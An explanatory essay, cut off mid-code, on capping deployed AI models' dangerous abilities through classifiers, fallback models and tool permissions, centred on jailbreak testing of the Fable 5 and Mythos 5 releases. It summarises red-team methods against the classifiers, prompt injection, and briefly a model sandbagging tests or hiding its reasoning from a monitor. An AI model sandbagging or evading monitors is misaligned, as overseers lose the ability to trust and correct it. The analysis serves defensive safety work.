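# Enforcing capability ceilings on deployed AI models without retraining them

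## What a capability ceiling is and where it can be imposed

A capability ceiling is an upper limit on how well a deployed AI system can perform a class of tasks, no matter who uses it or how hard they try within a stated budget. Developers and governments want such limits when a model already on the market has abilities they would rather keep from the public.

A company might have been selling access to a coding model for two weeks when an outside tester shows that the model can write working attacks on hospital software. By then, other firms would have built products on it. The company would want to put the same model back on sale within days, without that one ability. Training a replacement on data without the offensive material would take months and might not work. Experiments with the data for pretraining, the first and often the costliest stage of building a model, can be expensive,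 error-prone and slow to give results, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The company could also withdraw the model, but then every customer would lose all of it. The US developer Anthropic took an approach like the one this company would want with a model it released in June 2026. Its safeguards hand questions on some topics to a weaker model, according to the launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

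### Ability, inclination and reach

A limit can act on what the model can do, on what it is inclined to do, or on what a user can reach. A model that never learned how to make a nerve agent cannot explain how to do it. A model that did learn may still refuse because its developer trained it to. If the model would answer, a filter can block the question before it reaches the model. The user gets no instructions in any of these cases, and the difference shows only when the user keeps trying. Rewording the question may get past a refusal, and a filter may miss an unusual question, but if the model lacks the knowledge, the user has to find it elsewhere.

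Researchers distinguish a model's capability, what it is able to do, from its propensity, what it is inclined to do. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), propensities indicate whether a system would use its capabilities in ways that undermine human control. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, treats both as intrinsic to the system and contrasts them with external factors: the setting it runs in, the means of action available to it, and its permissions. Apollo recommends working on the external factors because so many questions about capabilities remain unresolved.

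Industry practice divides in much the same way. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, separates methods that limit a model's knowledge from methods that shape its behaviour, and both from detection and access control. It classes refusal training as behavioural alignment, not as a limit on capability. A ceiling can use any of these methods because it is a property of the deployed system, not of the underlying model (the trained weights with no added safeguards).

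### The definition

Let *D* be a set of tasks, say a hundred exercises in exploiting software flaws, and let *A* be the set of attempts that a given adversary can afford. An attempt *a* is a complete way of going about the tasks: the prompts, the tools, the number of retries, perhaps some fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). Write *s*(*a*, *D*) for the share of the tasks that the system completes under that attempt. The ceiling holds at level *c* if

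$$\max_{a \in A} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,s(a, D)\,] \;\le\; c$$

The formula means that even the best attempt the adversary has the resources to make has an expected score no higher than *c*. It uses an expectation because models sample their answers, so the same prompt may succeed once and fail the next time. It uses a maximum because the adversary chooses the attempt.

The maximum also covers attempts made up of several requests. Suppose a plain request produces a usable result 5% of the time, and the user can recognise a usable result on sight. Then asking twenty times and keeping the best result is also an attempt in *A*. If the tries are independent, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A system that scores 5% on a single try therefore has no ceiling at 5% unless something stops the later requests.

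*D* must also be chosen carefully because the score is an average. A jailbreak (a way of prompting that gets past safeguards) that opens one task in a hundred raises the score by at most one point, even if that task is the main concern. A developer who fears one particular weapon should therefore define *D* narrowly. Choosing *c* requires a judgement about harm. One defensible choice is the level of models that anyone can already use, since holding a system below that level denies an attacker very little.

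No tester can try everything in *A*. A test covers some subset *T*, and the best score in a subset can never exceed the best score in the whole:

$$\max_{a \in T} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,s(a, D)\,] \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,s(a, D)\,]$$

So one attempt that reliably scores above *c* refutes the ceiling, while a thousand that stay below it show only that those thousand failed to exceed it. This would be true even with unlimited runs of each attempt, and real tests also have sampling error. Elicitation is any effort to bring out a model's full ability, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test found and the ability a better effort would have found. Test scores alone do not give the size of this gap. Developers know that unsuccessful attempts do not rule out a later success. Government bodies, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands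 of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a whole class of harmful tasks, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* still said that someone was likely to find one eventually.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) distinguishes two arguments a developer might make for releasing a model. The first is that safeguards keep the risk of misuse below a set level. The second is that the model's abilities pose no unacceptable risk even without safeguards. A ceiling on a model with dangerous abilities has to rest on the first argument, unless someone has actually removed those abilities from the weights.

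### Where a limit can act, and what "without retraining" covers

An operator can impose a ceiling without changing the underlying model. The outermost place to do this is at the model's inputs and outputs, where a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system, determines whether to block an exchange. Instead of refusing a flagged request, the operator can pass it to a less capable model, which is called fallback. The operator can also restrict the model's tools. For example, a model with no network connection may write an attack but cannot launch it. Finally, the operator can ration compute with a token budget, which caps the amount of text a model may read and write on a task.

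An operator can also intervene further inside the model, on its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a text. The operator can read them with a small detector called a probe, or change the model's behaviour by adding or removing a fixed direction, called a steering vector, as the model runs. The last place to intervene is the weights. Unlearning makes a small change to a trained model, or to how it is run, to remove specific knowledge and leave the rest.

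How deeply a method intervenes in a system affects whether it can remove a capability or only suppress it. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) defines suppression as hiding a capability and removal as ensuring that nobody can elicit it again. Filters and steering can only suppress a capability. Changing the weights might remove it, though the paper cites several studies in which supposedly unlearned knowledge came back.

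Imposing a ceiling at the outer places also takes less computing. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) rates the computing needs of run-time controls as negligible to moderate and those of changes to pretraining data as very high. It also rates run-time controls as the easiest to modify, which helps an operator who needs to act quickly but equally helps anyone who gains control of the system and wants to remove the limit.

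"Without retraining" means without repeating the pretraining or main post-training of the underlying model. Other training can still take place, such as when developers train and retrain classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how, in the summer of 2026, the company rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier, made new training data from them and retrained the classifier without having to change the underlying model. Finding a steering vector takes a dataset and some computation beforehand. Unlearning edits the model's weights, often through a short round of fine-tuning, but it counts as "without retraining" because the change is small compared with the training that produced the model.

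Filtering the pretraining data and distillation, in which a developer trains a new, narrower model from a broad one, both fall outside "without retraining." Filtering can work well. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) kept a stand-in for knowledge about biological threats out of its models and found no loss of unrelated abilities, and the filtering took less than 1% of the training compute. But filtering has to come before training, so applying it to an existing model means repeating the training, which uses nearly all the compute.

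### Four adversaries

The set *A* depends on who is trying. Most users can only write prompts, so they can reword and retry but cannot remove the operator's safeguards. They can also supply outside material, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that dangerous knowledge placed in the prompt can get around a limit on what the model itself knows. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that a capable model may also reconstruct missing knowledge from the harmless facts it kept.

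A customer who can fine-tune a model can also change its weights. If they do this through the developer's own service, they still can't change the classifiers or tool permissions, so only refusal training and unlearning are exposed. Unlearning is unlikely to hold up well. The Forum says that targeted fine-tuning on a small dataset may restore what unlearning removed, which is known as relearning.

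Anyone who has the weights, whether the developer published them or somebody stole them, can run a private copy without the classifiers, fallback, permissions, token budgets and steering vectors that an operator applies around the model or while it runs. Only the developer's changes to the weights remain, and the holder can alter those by fine-tuning. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that controlling the training data is the most robust defence for open-weight models, but it is too late for a developer with a finished model to do that.

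For equal spending, these sets are roughly nested. The fine-tuning customer can try everything a user with prompts can, and the holder of the weights can try more still. A larger *A* can raise the maximum but not lower it, so a ceiling that holds against someone with the weights also holds against someone with a chat window. A developer who has shown only that a ceiling holds against chat users can't conclude that it holds against someone with the weights.

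The model itself can also be the adversary. It may deliberately perform below its real ability on a test (sandbagging), so that it scores under *c* and the developer wrongly concludes that it is within the limit. It may also work around a limit in use, for example by keeping its real reasoning out of the text that a monitor reads. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* says that sufficient safety measures might control a system that does not share its developer's aims. It adds that the measures needed depend on how capable the system is, and that researchers dispute whether any would be enough for a highly capable one.

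### Is this a separate goal from alignment?

Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish capability control from alignment. They define capability control as inhibiting or erasing specific capacities so that nobody can elicit them, whether in good faith or bad. Alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values, depends on context, because an explanation that suits a classroom may be criminal assistance elsewhere. Attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control is meant to apply regardless of context, so detailed guidance on making a human pathogen deadlier would be off limits to everyone.

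The paper sorts the methods into three levels. At the data level, a developer filters, curates or synthesises the training data. This requires finding nearly every example that feeds the unwanted capability, and missing some means training the model again. At the model level, the developer alters weights or activations, which the paper calls learning-based control. An incomplete set of examples can be enough here, but later training can reverse the result. At the system level, the operator sets rules on inputs, outputs and tools. The paper covers system prompts, filters, monitors of the model's written reasoning and information-flow rules, but not compute budgets, which also belong at this level. Some system-level rules can give a firm guarantee, such as one that blocks a model's access to a bank account whenever untrusted text has influenced the model. None of them restricts someone who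 runs the weights privately. The paper recommends using all three levels because each fails in its own way.

An absolute prohibition is stricter than a ceiling, which specifies a level and a budget. The paper concedes that current methods fall short of prohibition. It also addresses the objection that knowledge in a large model is too diffuse to cut out, arguing that increasing the resources needed to elicit that knowledge is still worthwhile because most real adversaries have limited resources. In effect, this is an argument for a ceiling for a modest *A*.

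*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the AI governance research group GovAI, classifies safeguards differently. It lists two practices at the model level (filtering pretraining data and post-training techniques), two at deployment (monitoring and access control), and one at the governance level (evaluation before release). Counting evaluation as a safeguard makes sense if test results decide the terms of release, but any elicitation gap in the tests then carries over into every decision based on them. The paper covers misuse by non-state actors, so it does not address models that resist their own limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that such safeguards "do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts" and that evidence on their effectiveness across real uses is limited.

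The opposing view is that suppressing dangerous abilities is part of alignment training. This largely describes current practice, since developers train for alignment and suppression together with the same techniques, as Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge. In the strong form of this view, which they call "Alignment Sufficiency", a model that followed its developer's intentions perfectly would withhold dangerous help unprompted, so a separate control would be redundant. Another argument for this view is that the same virology serves vaccine research and weapons, so a system that considers context can help the vaccine researcher whom a flat ban would block.

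Siddiqui and colleagues reply that a refusal which depends on context fails when the user lies about the context, so it needs a hard backstop. They also conjecture that capability control causes most of the performance loss usually blamed on alignment, and cite overblocking, the refusal of harmless requests, in support. They acknowledge that the source of this loss is hard to isolate because developers combine alignment and capability control.

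The case for a backstop is good, but the backstop still needs context. Somebody has to decide which requests belong in *D*, and much of Anthropic's work in rewriting its biology rules went into writing detailed exemptions for benign uses. A better reason to keep alignment and capability ceilings apart is that they need different tests. An alignment test checks whether the model behaves as its developer intends, while a ceiling test measures the highest score that a hostile and inventive person can get out of the system on a given budget. A model can behave as intended with nearly all of its users and still do badly on the ceiling test.

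## Classifiers and fallback: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers covering several hazardous subjects. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights but lifts some of those safeguards. At first, only members of Project Glasswing, a programme for vetted organisations that defend critical software, could use it. Because the two products had identical training, any difference in their scores must come from the safeguards or from chance, which makes the ceiling easier to measure.

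Anthropic had withheld an earlier model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release since April because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. A general release required better safeguards. In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the cyber safeguards, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Fable 5's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers. Another covers help with frontier AI development. Anthropic first used a hidden limit on that help, but withdrew it within days. An operator can lift these limits one at a time. For its biology access programme, Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards and leave the cyber ones on. The same weights can therefore have a different ceiling for each subject and each group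 of customers. The public evidence is richest for cybersecurity.

### From a request to a block

Suppose a user asks Fable 5, running as a coding agent, to turn a known browser flaw into a working attack. A probe reads the model's activations as it processes the conversation. The model has to compute these numbers anyway, so the probe can screen all traffic with little extra compute. If the probe detects something suspicious, the conversation goes to a separate language model that Anthropic trained as a classifier. Their combined results determine whether the system blocks the exchange.

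What the user gets after a block depends on the interface. Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps automatically send the request to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, and notify the user of the switch. The Messages API, which developers use to build their own products, by default returns the reason for the block and no answer. Developers can write their own fallback or switch on Anthropic's. Some other Claude interfaces always fall back, with no setting to change this, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two products.

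Anthropic modelled the design on its constitutional classifiers, which it introduced in early 2025. The "constitution" is a written list of rules about what the protected model may and may not help with. A language model generates many example exchanges from these rules, and the developer uses them to train two classifiers, one for what users send and one for what the model writes. The first version added almost a quarter to the cost of running the model. In the next generation, Anthropic reduced that cost by screening traffic with probes first, so that the expensive classifier runs only on what they flag.

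Anthropic trained Fable 5's cyber classifiers on a collection of harmful exchanges, along with variants that imitated the jailbreaks it was most worried about. It then used automated attackers to generate new attacks and added these to the training data. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, because it sees them as the route to widespread abuse.

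### How much ability the fallback removes

Let *p* be the probability that the safeguard flags a task, *u* the underlying model's score and *f* the fallback model's score. If nothing useful happens before the flag, the expected score of the whole system is

$$s = p\,f + (1 - p)\,u$$

An outright refusal sets *f* to zero. With fallback, the ceiling is at least *f*, the weaker model's ability, which the operator sets by choosing the fallback model. The ceiling stays near that level only while *p* stays near one, so an attacker tries to lower *p*.

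Anthropic measured *u* on Mythos 5 with its safeguards off. Opus 4.8's results on the same tests give *f*.

| Test | What it counts | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Trials ending in a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% | 90% |
| ExploitBench | Mean milestones reached, out of 16 | 10.75 | 5.56 | 48% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets with a write primitive or better | 32.4% | 18.2% | 44% |
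| OSS-Fuzz | Targets with at least a crash | 80.0% | 61.5% | 23% |
| CyberGym | Known flaws reproduced on one try | 83.8% | 78.1% | 7% |

The last column shows the share of Mythos 5's score that is lost if Opus 4.8 answers instead. It ranges from 7% to 90%, depending on the kind of work each test requires. In each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, the model receives a description of a known flaw in an open-source project and has to reproduce it. Opus 4.8 can already do most of these tasks, so switching to it lowers the score little. In OSS-Fuzz, an Anthropic test on about 830 entry points into open-source software, the model gets no clues about where the flaws are. The lowest grade is for a crash, and a higher one is for a write primitive, which lets an attacker alter memory that should be out of reach.

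ExploitBench and Firefox 147 test a model's ability to exploit software flaws. ExploitBench takes 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and counts how many of 16 milestones a model reaches, from executing the faulty code to running code of its own choosing. Firefox 147 starts from crashes that an earlier Claude model found in that version of the browser, and requires an exploit that copies a secret file. In this test, Opus 4.8 often gained control of a processor register but rarely turned that into a full exploit. Mythos 5 usually produced a full exploit, with a success rate of 88.4%. The test environment left out the browser's process sandbox and some other defences, so this rate does not measure how often Mythos 5 could break into real Firefox installations.

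This fallback therefore does much to keep the public from building browser exploits but almost nothing to keep it from reproducing known bugs, a difference that a single figure for "cyber ability" would hide.

Anthropic published no separate cyber scores for Fable 5. It reasoned that the classifiers fired consistently across the cyber tests, so Fable 5's performance must be nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. This holds if nobody is trying to evade the classifiers. On ExploitBench the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes, or 99.3%, though the exact rate is uncertain with so few misses. With *p* at 0.993, the formula gives an expected 5.60 milestones, compared with 5.56 for Opus 4.8 alone. If an attacker could bring *p* down to one half, the figure would be 8.16. Ordinary users may also get less than the Opus column suggests, because Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards and Anthropic ran ExploitBench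 with all safeguards off.

### Twenty-seven turns

On ExploitBench, the flag came after an average of 27 turns, in episodes that could last 300. Until then the user had the full model, and the user keeps whatever it wrote. In 27 turns, an agent can read the vulnerable code, compare it with the patch and form a theory of the bug, and some episodes may have run much longer before the flag.

If the conversation then falls back to Opus 4.8, the weaker model may also receive the stronger model's notes. The formula above doesn't account for any help from these notes, so the combined system's true score could be somewhat higher than predicted. Running Fable 5 on the same episodes with fallback on would measure the difference.

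One result from the launch suggests that the head start is small. Anthropic ran cyber evaluations with Fable 5 set to block instead of falling back, and the model made no progress. But nobody was trying to evade the safeguards in those runs, and scores for separate episodes don't show what a patient attacker could assemble from partial work across many of them.

### Attempts to get past the classifiers

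The UK's AISI made the most progress of any outside group. Within a few hours of getting access to the launch version, its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they had extended it to agentic work, where it sometimes allowed several malicious steps in a row but did not reliably last through a long task. AISI was still adapting the attack when Fable 5 went on sale. It cautioned that these were interim results from a short testing period, and that the time its team needed did not show how Fable 5 compared with other models.

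Another outside partner, which Anthropic did not name, found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-turn cyber requests, with or without one of 30 public jailbreaks. This is compatible with AISI's finding because Anthropic could train against attacks like these beforehand, whereas AISI's staff developed a new technique against the system they were testing.

Anthropic also paid for jailbreaks through a bug bounty run with the security company Gray Swan. By June 5 the public part had drawn about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated at roughly 1,000 hours of effort. They produced no universal jailbreak and two successes on single tasks, both among the simpler ones. Participants in the public part attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, with the same classifier but a different probe. The private part targeted Fable 5 and drew 2,000 submissions, none successful. Participants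 had no API access, so they could not heavily automate their attacks. They also could not rewind a conversation after a block, and a real attacker may be able to do both.

Anthropic's own automated attacker had those advantages. It was a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without harmlessness training, with up to 400 turns per task and the ability to reset the conversation whenever the safeguards stopped it. Models like Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete the tasks, so failure would point to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. The attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, each with its default safeguards, but got Fable 5 to complete just 5%.

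Of the contracted testers, Trajectory Labs had the most success. It found a strategy that got Opus 4.8, behind safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, to exploit a Firefox flaw. The strategy already worked on an earlier version of the safeguards, and adapting it to the launch version took five days. That is a lot of work for one task, but a criminal group or an intelligence service could do it. Anthropic had expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, so the result roughly matches its forecast.

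Trajectory Labs tested again in late summer, this time on the successor model, Fable 5.1. In about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests, it did not get a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 classes one of these as permitted bug-fixing. In the other ten sessions, Fable 5.1 supplied only material that Anthropic's rules allow, though in four of them a less capable second model eventually helped produce a working exploit. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided. The four sessions are still a problem for a method that judges exchanges one at a time, because the harm came from combining permitted material with the second model's help.

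Anthropic defends against attacks spread over many requests by reviewing past requests. To do this, it requires customers of its Mythos-class models to accept 30 days of data retention, a condition that it admits has real drawbacks with business customers. The retained data can help the company find and block a jailbreak after somebody has used it, but the company cannot take back what the user has already received.

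Stealing the weights would bypass all these safeguards, so the ceiling also depends on the security of Anthropic's servers. In the June system card, Anthropic estimated that a highly sophisticated and well-resourced state actor making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by theft, but it did not think such actors were prioritising this.

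### June 12 to July 1: withdrawal and return

The US government stopped sales of Fable 5 three days after they began. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the government sent Anthropic an export control directive on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States.

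The directive took effect immediately. It was aimed at only some users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic complied and objected on the same day. It wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were grounds for recalling a product, no frontier developer could release new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process with clear technical grounds.

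Anthropic then ran the tasks from the Amazon report on other models. Many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration.

If the ceiling is the level of models that anyone can already use, the finding did not breach it. The classifiers missed something that Anthropic meant them to block, but the same output was available elsewhere. This is a good argument about the outputs in the report but a weaker one about the technique. Weaker models can find the same easy flaws, but that doesn't show what Fable 5 might have found in harder code with the same prompting. Anthropic's position was that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models and gave access only to routine defensive work.

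Anthropic nonetheless trained a new classifier to target the reported behaviour. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed with Anthropic that they were extraordinarily strong.

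On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day. Anthropic had changed the ceiling in under three weeks, but it had burdened customers to block something that, by its own account, was hardly dangerous.

### The safety margin

A classifier has to distinguish between requests that look alike. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as building ransomware or sabotaging a power grid, are far more useful to attackers than to defenders. High-risk dual uses include exploit development and penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission. Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, tend towards defence. Benign uses include secure coding, debugging and analysing existing malware.

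Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to block the prohibited and high-risk categories completely. It also designed them to block a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this band of probably harmless but blocked requests the safety margin. With a wide margin, a jailbreak that slightly shifts the classifier's output will usually unlock only requests within the margin, while dangerous requests stay blocked. Anthropic set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and regards the jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor ones that got into the margin or slightly past it.

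The margin works because most of what it blocks is harmless, but this also means it disrupts legitimate users. At launch the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. If, for illustration, they triggered in exactly 5% and one session in a thousand was malicious, 49 of every 50 interrupted sessions would belong to innocent users, even if the classifiers caught every malicious session. The interruptions are also spread unevenly, since a security engineer triggers the classifiers constantly while a novelist may never trigger them.

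One rule Anthropic set in the summer was meant to block "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, meaning the discovery of flaws that other widely available models could not find, and to allow the rest. Anthropic reasoned that defenders gain more than attackers when somebody finds and responsibly discloses a flaw, so limiting the search for ordinary flaws would do harm. The rule was hard for any classifier to apply because nobody can tell from a request to review code how obscure its flaws will turn out to be.

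The September release replaced this with a clearer distinction that a classifier can apply. Fable 5.1 lets everyone search for flaws in source code but still blocks the search in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which software is usually sold. Defenders normally have the source code of their own products, while attackers often have only the compiled version. The rule still lets some attackers look for flaws in open-source software, and it blocks some defenders who need to examine programs they bought.

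### Grading a jailbreak

The June dispute was partly about how to describe a jailbreak's severity. The government and Anthropic had no agreed terms, so one side could treat a jailbreak as an emergency while the other called it routine. After the return, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

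Four scores go into the level:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or offensive tasks on which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

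The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Reviewers may not lower this level, but they may raise it, for example when a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, no matter how broad or easy the jailbreak is.

These scores correspond closely to the parts of a capability ceiling. Capability gain measures how far the output exceeds the permitted level, and breadth measures how much of the task set the jailbreak unlocks. The last two concern the attacker's budget, since most attackers can't carry out a technique that takes months of specialist work, but anyone can use one posted on a forum.

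The zero-gain rule would quickly settle a case like Amazon's. If weaker models can produce everything the jailbreak did, the finding is informational. Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell just before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

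Because this baseline moves, a jailbreak can become less severe when rival models improve, even if no one fixes it. That is reasonable for a measure of added harm, but the owner of an unpatched system is no safer. The developer also has a conflict of interest if it scores jailbreaks that could lead to a recall of its own product. Anthropic describes the draft as an early version and has asked academics, civil society and governments to criticize it.

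### The cost to defenders

The main objection to this arrangement is that it restrains the wrong people. Security teams that obey the rules lose the best available model for legal and useful work, while criminals can download a model with open weights, strip out its refusals and work without any classifier. The June tests give this objection some support because Kimi K2.7, from a family of openly released models, found every flaw that had caused the alarm over Fable 5. Fable 5 also blocks penetration testing and exploit development, which are everyday work for the people who protect hospitals and banks.

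The classifiers also lower performance outside security work. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) points to a 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The two models have identical weights, and the tasks that accounted for the gap had no cyber content. paddo also recalls that after the July return, many users believed Anthropic had made Fable 5 less intelligent, until an outside benchmarking firm showed that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

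Anthropic concedes much of this, but says it could not have sold the model to the public without the classifiers. It also says that more than 95% of early sessions involved no fallback, so they got performance effectively equal to Mythos 5's. The limits are meant to apply where the model offers attackers something they cannot get elsewhere. Anthropic offers vetted access to defenders who need the restricted capabilities.

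The test results support each side on different tasks. Opus 4.8 trails Mythos 5 by less than six percentage points at reproducing known flaws, so a limit there denies attackers little and inconveniences many defenders. At writing browser exploits, Mythos 5 scored 88.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 8.8%, and in June no open model gave attackers a substitute for that capability. The defenders' complaint is therefore strongest against the safety margin and weakest against the block on exploit development. As open models improve, limits that stay the same will provide less and less protection while still inconveniencing defenders.

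Anthropic has expanded its trusted access programmes accordingly. Glasswing gave Mythos to a small group of organisations securing the most critical software, while a separate Cyber Verification Program served vetted security professionals. In October, Anthropic enlarged the second programme. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers of access, and security teams can apply for the one that suits their work. Each tier offers the most capable models with fewer blocking classifiers. Anthropic has a corresponding programme for the life sciences. Customers on Claude's enterprise plan can also use Mythos indirectly, without joining either programme, through Claude Security, which scans their code for flaws and suggests repairs.

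Fable's limit applies to anyone with a general account. A person who deceives the vetting process or takes over an approved account gets past much of that limit without a jailbreak, so the identity checks need as much testing as the classifiers.

### From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2

The underlying model has improved twice since June, but the cyber fallback has not changed. Mythos 5.1 produced full exploits in 98.0% of the Firefox 147 trials. Fable 5.1 continued to send cyber requests to Opus 4.8, which produced them in 8.8%. The June system card described falling back to the newest Opus model, which by then was Opus 5. Opus 5 scored 52.4%, so using it would have raised the ceiling on that test about sixfold. Keeping an older model as the fallback is a simple way to hold the ceiling fixed while newer models improve. The drawback is that a user whose harmless request triggers the classifier now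 gets a response from a model that is further behind the one they were using.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. The two again share one underlying model, and Mythos is available by application, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Cyber requests still fall back to Opus 4.8, while flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. API customers have to configure the fallback themselves.

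The largest change is in overblocking. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cyber blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. A lower block rate alone cannot show this, because a classifier would block less whether it had become more precise or more lax. Finding out which happened requires new attacks on Fable 5.2, similar to AISI's work in June.

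On CVE Rediscovery, an Anthropic test with 1,829 published software flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the flaws. Opus 5.5, a generally available model, found 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. This gap is again much narrower than the gap in exploiting flaws was in June, which fits Anthropic's decision to relax the limits on finding flaws and keep the limits on exploiting them.

OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives people and organisations more permissive models for security work after they verify their identity. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61% on the CyScenarioBench test, against 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. But each company's score comes from its own set of tasks, so the two figures do not show which company gives its vetted customers the stronger tool.

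## Tool and permission limits: the CaMeL design

A classifier has to classify every request, and it sometimes makes mistakes. Permission limits don't depend on classifying requests correctly, so an agent with no means of making payments can't make one, however the request is worded.

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a model inside software that turns some of this text into actions. The model writes the name of a tool and the details of the call, and the software runs the call and returns the result to the model. The same model can therefore draft a bank transfer in one product and carry it out in another. The operator controls the software and can withdraw a tool within minutes without changing the model.

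### Least privilege

Operators usually combine several kinds of permission. An allowlist names the tools, commands or web addresses that an agent may use, and the software blocks everything else. A scoped credential is a key that works only for a narrow purpose, such as reading one mailbox for an hour. Read-only access lets an agent read records but not change them. Network isolation cuts the agent off from the internet, and a sandbox runs its code on an isolated virtual computer. The software can also wait for a person's approval before taking a risky action.

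In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the privileges its job requires. For example, an agent that copies invoices into a spreadsheet needs to read one folder and write to one file. Its operator should not give it access to email, so that neither a mistake nor a trick can make it send any. Saltzer and Schroeder also called for complete mediation, which means checking every access, with no way around the check. Removing a tool achieves little if the agent can still reach the same service by another route.

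*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that allowlists are too coarse to take account of context, and that people who have to approve many actions get tired and stop paying attention. Neither allowlists nor human approval tracks information from one step to the next, so an agent with permission to read a confidential file and permission to send email can leak the file by reading it and emailing its contents.

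### One request, step by step

CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, tracks information as it moves between steps. It is meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and an agent that reads them obeys as if they came from its user. CaMeL builds on software developer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent between two models, so that the one deciding what to do never reads untrusted material.

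Suppose a user asks an agent to email the latest budget in a shared folder to the accountant named in it. In CaMeL, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe it in *CaMeLoT*, a planning model reads this request but none of the user's files. It writes the whole plan in advance as a short program in a restricted form of Python. Simplified, the program might be:

```
budget  = find_latest_file("shared/budget")
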